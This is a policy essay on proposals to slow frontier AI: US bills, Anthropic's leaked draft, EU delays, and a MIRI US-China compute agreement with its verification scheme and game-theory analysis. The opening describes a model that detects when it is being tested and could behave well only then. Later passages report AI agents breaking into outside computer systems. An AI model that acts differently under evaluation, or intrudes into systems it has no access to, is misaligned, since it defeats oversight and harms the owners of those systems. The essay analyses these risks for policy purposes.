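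Suppose a regulator is 80 percent confident that a model has no hidden harmful aims, and the law requires 99 percent. To raise the odds from 4:1 to 99:1, the company needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Current tests provide much weaker evidence. OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). If a dangerous model detected tests at that rate, and behaved well when it did and badly otherwise, a safe model would be only twice as likely to pass. Further tests help only if the model can't detect them by the same clues.

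A regulator who honestly applied the 99 percent standard might therefore approve nothing, in effect imposing a pause that Congress never voted for. A regulator under pressure to approve something might accept a weak case, and the law would then not slow anyone. Leaving the judgement to the company is no better. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had been unable to judge the model's safety.

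Companies could also tailor their risk reports to satisfy the regulator. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's AI safety law and another that it treats as its real policy.

Fist, Khan and colleagues combine two of these ideas in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They propose specifying when automated research becomes dangerous, and giving companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research only past that point. This avoids slowing anyone too early, but the government would have to agree on the thresholds and build the auditing system before it needed them.

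### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest of these proposals in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying advanced models. Companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison.

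The bill would also ban "precursor" traits, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

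Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said themselves that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a ban on possessing a system with any one of these traits is much broader than a ban on building the next system. The wording is also vague, because an engineer can't easily know in advance whether a model "could lead to" something that doesn't exist yet. A limit measured in days or chip-hours would be easier to check. Criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations make this vagueness more serious.

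The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). A narrower ban would still need to define the term, which the longer bill uses only once and does not explain.

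### Anthropic's leaked bill

Amodei's November proposals came six weeks after his company had suffered an embarrassing leak. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Compared with the leaked draft, Amodei's essay asks for more on each of the points in dispute:

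| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Need no licence | Government agencies or evaluators they license must test frontier models |
| **Blocking a model** | Government must show a court that a catastrophe is imminent | Government can block an unacceptable risk through an administrative process |
| **State laws** | Overrides some of them | States should be free to go further in most areas |

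The court standard was the weakest part of the draft. By the time a government can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it may have only days left to act, and the harm from a badly trained model might not appear until months after the decision to train it. A reasonable argument for involving judges is that officials could otherwise use the power against a company they disliked. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism.

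Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The essay may therefore indicate the company's eventual position, but legislators should judge the company by the text it supports when a committee is negotiating each clause.

### The European Union's postponement

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Among other things, the Act places duties on those who supply or use "high-risk" AI, such as systems that choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. It doesn't limit the speed of development, but what happened after it passed is a partial test of whether worries about competitiveness can weaken an existing law.

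In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay to the EU's AI Act, partly for the sake of competitiveness. The European Commission said there would be no pause, but that November it proposed one in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone high-risk systems** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
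| **High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Competitiveness was only one reason for the delay, and some delay would have been sensible even if Europe had no rivals. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The companies had also asked for a delay to the separate duties on general-purpose models, which include risk assessments for the most capable ones. These duties are the part of the law closest to frontier AI, and they took effect on schedule in August 2025, so industry pressure did not weaken every part of the law. But they mostly require paperwork and testing. A compute cap would cost the leading companies far more, giving them more reason to fight it, and a start date two years away would give them time to do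 so if Congress set one.

### The case against a speed limit

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is that its benefits would arrive later. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, give new cures and abundant robotic labour as examples, and they aren't sure that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh this drawback. Semafor's *View* argues that existing models could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped today. That answers much of the economic objection, particularly if a cap shifts computing from research to serving customers, but it does little for patients whose cures depend on models that haven't been built.

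Slowing AI would delay large medical benefits, which have to be weighed against the chance of preventing a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose better AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay leads to 6 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI carries even a 5 percent risk of extinction would probably accept that trade, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a year of extra safety work would achieve nothing, has no reason to.

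In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question whether the speed of development matters as much as either side assumes. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, because a hospital or a court has to change how it works before a better model makes much difference there. They want institutional reform and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

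This argument is persuasive about jobs and productivity, but less so about hacking, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't have to wait for any institution to adopt them. Resilience would help there too, but repairing old software and securing biology laboratories takes years, and slower development of frontier AI would give people more time to do it. Governments can pay for these defences without settling the argument over speed limits, which is a good reason to start with them.

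Speed limits might also protect the biggest companies from new competitors, though this depends on the design. A start-up can less easily afford to prepare a safety case than Google can. A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect if it covers only models that advance the frontier, because it holds back the leaders while others catch up. The effect of a cap on the share of computing falls between these two. Fifteen percent of a giant company's chips may still exceed everything a start-up owns, so Congress would probably have to exempt small developers.

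Regulators will also make mistakes. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that a department with the power to decide which models may proceed could become political. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry plausible. A fixed number of days or a fixed share of computing leaves officials less room for favouritism than a safety case does, but nobody knows the right number, so the limit could be wrong from the start.

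David Sacks has pointed to product liability as an alternative, an argument that ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses. Companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and victims can sue only after the harm is done. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

A limit could also lead to a surge in AI progress when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if either the government lifts the limit abruptly or companies evade it, and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. If the 15 percent cap ended and a company went back to 64 percent overnight, its research computing would more than quadruple. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof therefore prefers gradually rising caps over an absolute pause.

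The most influential objection in Washington is that development would continue elsewhere. Daniel Castro, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says China is unlikely to stop if the United States does, according to RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026). American companies might also move their research abroad. The November chip rule would not prevent this, because it exempts American buyers in countries such as Malaysia. A speed limit would therefore have to apply to a company's data centres wherever they are.

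Casar replies that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow them too, as MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. Limits on research would therefore reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

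Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies more on chips and estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing as China. If American companies used 15 percent of theirs for research and Chinese companies used 64 percent, the Americans together would still have about twice as much research computing. But American companies don't work together, an objection Parrack considers. If four companies shared the American total equally, each would have only about half as much research computing as a single project that pooled all of China's. A unilateral cap looks manageable while Chinese companies compete with one another, but much riskier if Beijing merges their efforts.

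## A proposed US-China agreement to slow AI

An agreement with China could remove the danger of capping American companies alone, if each government could check that the other was complying. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. They doubt that anyone will learn to control superintelligence before somebody builds it, so they want to halt work towards it until it can be controlled, possibly for decades.

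### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. MIRI hopes nearly every other country would join, and those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

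The main limits are on how many arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²²** | No permission needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴** | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
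| **Above 10²⁴** | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| **Above 10²³, to train an existing model further** | Banned |

The ban would start well below the frontier. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about four times the permitted 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download, but nobody could legally improve them much.

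Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would update a register of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

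The draft would also outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and says governments could watch for it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could escalate to disrupting the forbidden project themselves.

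### How many chips would cross the threshold?

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves half of that, each chip does about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so a developer would need about 780 chips to reach 10²⁴ in that time.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 15 days | 4 years | 400 years |
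| **780** | 7 hours | 30 days | 8 years |
| **100,000** | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

MIRI puts the first figure at about one week because it assumes the chips run at full speed. Either way, a cheat with a single group of 16 hidden chips would need years to cross the main threshold. Fifty such groups could cross it in about a month if they could train one model together. The draft forbids that too, but inspectors would have more trouble finding 50 small rooms than one data centre.

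### How each side would check the other

Verification would begin with finding the chips. Only a few factories make them, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the production line. For older chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from informants. Neither government would trust the other's list of chips, so each would also use its own intelligence agencies.

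Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres and compare the chips with the register. Inspection is the best-tested part of the plan. Inspectors from both sides made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. A foreign observer could count battleships from outside, but a data centre may look much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper from 2023:

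1. At random moments, each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The company keeps records of every training run, including the data and code.
3. An inspector picks a snapshot and asks which run it came from.
4. The inspector repeats a small part of that run on trusted chips and checks that the result matches.

Random checks can catch a fairly small violation. Suppose a company secretly uses 780 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre for a forbidden run that lasts a month. Each check takes a snapshot of a random chip at a random moment and has a 0.78 percent chance of landing on the run, so 300 checks during the month have about a 90 percent chance of catching it. This works only if the company can't tamper with the snapshots.

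The last task is to protect secrets. The draft would have inspectors read a company's code and data under supervision, and would bar them from taking storage devices away. A company could also hand over a digital fingerprint of its records, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about them but would no longer match if anyone altered them. However, the technical body could ask for a copy of the finished model, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Military data centres would be even harder to inspect, since few generals would let a rival inspect the computers that help them plan a war.

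| Task | Available now | Still experimental |
|---|---|---|
| **Find the chips** | Sales records, satellites, electricity data, informants | Chips that securely report their location |
| **Inspect data centres** | Site visits, serial numbers, seals | Remote checks that could replace visits |
| **Check what chips did** | Inspectors on site who read the code before a run | Tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips |
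| **Protect secrets** | Supervised access and digital fingerprints | Checks that reveal only whether a run was legal |

MIRI would therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and replace some of them with on-chip monitoring once it works. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an outline of a rival proposal, estimates that verification technology would take one to two years to develop. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from people who want an agreement, and they leave out the time governments would need to negotiate access. The START I negotiations took nine years.

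### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Even if inspectors enforced the limit perfectly, it would restrict AI less each year as algorithms improve. MIRI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates about six times.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders could not enforce a compute threshold without access to a company's records.

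Training a model with 10²⁶ operations uses a hundred times the draft's limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match that model within the limit after about 4.2 years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take about 2.6 years.

Hidden chips would become more dangerous at the same rate. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The limit would start at 16 chips and fall below a single H100 in three years at the slower rate of progress, or in two at the faster rate. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which MIRI thinks may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

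This is MIRI's reason for restricting research. If the ban cut algorithmic progress to 20 percent a year, closing the hundredfold gap would take about 25 years. But progress is uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of seven. A similar discovery might fit in a few pages, and counting chips would not reveal it.

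Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Limits on chips would therefore slow algorithmic progress to some extent, even if some banned research continued.

A more immediate problem is that MIRI designed the draft for a world in which AI could not yet do much AI research. MIRI warns that once models can substantially automate that work, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Given how much research Anthropic's models already do, an agreement signed now might need those more intrusive controls from the start.

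### Plan A and the threat of sabotage

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around what it calls Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government regulates its own companies and checks what the other's companies are doing. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when both countries pause development at about the level of the best human experts so they can work on alignment.

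Plan A would track about 98.5 percent of AI chips. A secret project that gathered all the rest would have about one sixty-sixth as much computing power as the legal projects, so it would struggle to keep up as long as they kept advancing. Under MIRI's halt, the legal projects would stop advancing, and even a slow secret project could eventually pass them. The halt therefore needs far tighter control of untracked chips than Plan A does.

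Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate with China, and he would accept either deal. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a state that sees a rival close to AI dominance to sabotage the rival's project, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from a dash for superintelligence. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

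Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects requires no treaty and very little trust, but each state must know what its rival is building and roughly when an attack would follow. A state that sees only a large data centre may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The delay from sabotage is also uncertain, because a developer can restart a ruined training run if it still has the chips and the code. And a state that expects an attack has a reason to hide its best project, which would make its rival's next judgement even worse.

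MIRI's draft also relies on force in the end. It would move chips into a few declared sites, partly to make them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. But its inspections would give governments better evidence before they decided whether to attack.

### When would both states prefer to pause?

In the moratorium model that Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, such a choice depends on three things. The capability gap determines how likely the leader is to win. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing does no harm, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm from losing control of superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1.

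A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose *C*. In the version of the model with the least uncertainty about the technology, a state that races while the other does not multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5.

Suppose two equal states are competing for a winner-take-all prize worth 1. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is the loss from a catastrophe relative to the prize. That exceeds 0.5 as long as *C* is below about 1.6. If the other state is already racing, joining the race is the better choice until *C* reaches about 8.9, because a state that pauses would still suffer from its rival's catastrophe and would probably lose the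 prize too.

The same formulas give these results for unequal states:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| **73%** | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| **88%** | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Between equal states, there is a wide range in which the outcome depends on trust. A large gap removes that range because the leader is likely to win anyway and has little reason to take risks, though the laggard may still race. A smaller prize lowers the cutoffs. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.5, the cutoffs for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.3 and 3.9. Sharing research or profits, as Plan A would to some extent, could make the prize smaller.

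A pause in this model is more attractive than a real one might be, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control. A real moratorium might last for decades without solving alignment, and both governments would go without the benefits in the meantime.

Leaders' decisions depend on the cost they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues' evidence that this perceived cost is rising comes mostly from open letters, American polls and new safety institutes in democracies. At the summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In this model, a president who perceives a low cost (*C*) and expects second place to be worth nothing will race, whatever the true danger.

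### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi took a much smaller step at their summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

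Neither statement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree when to alert each other. One likely reason for an alert is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal.

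A channel would be useful in such a case because the victim might think the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. The danger would be greater if both sides were pursuing a strategy of sabotage, since a runaway agent in a Chinese data centre would look like the attack Beijing was expecting.

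Trump made clear that the channel was separate from any slowdown. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year. The lead he claimed is longer than most of the measured gaps.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks includes this promise. China said in its account of the meeting only that AI should stay under human control, and mentioned no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise Bessent described would not have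 prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people had approved that target.

The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent leads the US side and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing announced after the September summit, was still unfinished in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

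None of these agreements limits training, chips or research, or lets either side inspect the other's data centres. They could still be a first stage. MIRI suggests reaching its full agreement through smaller steps that increase confidence and openness. A working incident channel would also require both governments to learn more about what their own companies are doing. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

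### Cheating, unequal terms and concentrated power

At least for large training runs, inspections and random checks are a reasonable answer to the usual objection that China or the United States would cheat in secret. But they would not stop a government that openly expelled the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the draft's main limit in about six hours and use 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks. Sanctions would take far longer to work. MIRI considered destroying existing chips to prevent this, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI. As a result, the other side would have only days or weeks to decide whether to attack.

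A country that openly broke the agreement would still have to turn a large training run into superintelligence, which might take many more runs and new ideas. Meanwhile, its rivals could restart their own projects. The most likely result may therefore be a return to the race rather than instant defeat for the other side, so a government that values the agreement has some reason to keep to it.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that verification doesn't settle the harder dispute over who keeps the lead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Washington would probably refuse this, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American advantage as containment. This objection is stronger than the worry about cheating, because better monitoring can't resolve it. Supporters could reply that a lead is worth less if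 the technology may destroy its owner, but that persuades only governments that already believe in the danger. Plan A itself puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

Other countries also object to the draft because it would let two governments decide what everyone else may train, and inspectors would monitor researchers as well as chips. Since new decisions need the consent of both governments, either could keep the restrictions in place after the rest of the world thought the danger had passed. MIRI replies that the present course concentrates power even more, since perhaps one to ten people at a company could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, governments would gain these powers long before the danger arose.

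The agreement would be hardest to enforce against countries outside it. Export controls and sanctions might stop a small state that depends on imported chips, but a nuclear-armed state could respond to an attack on its data centres by going to war. MIRI accepts the use of force because it considers superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A government that thought the risk much smaller would have little reason to start a war to prevent superintelligence, and its rivals would know that.
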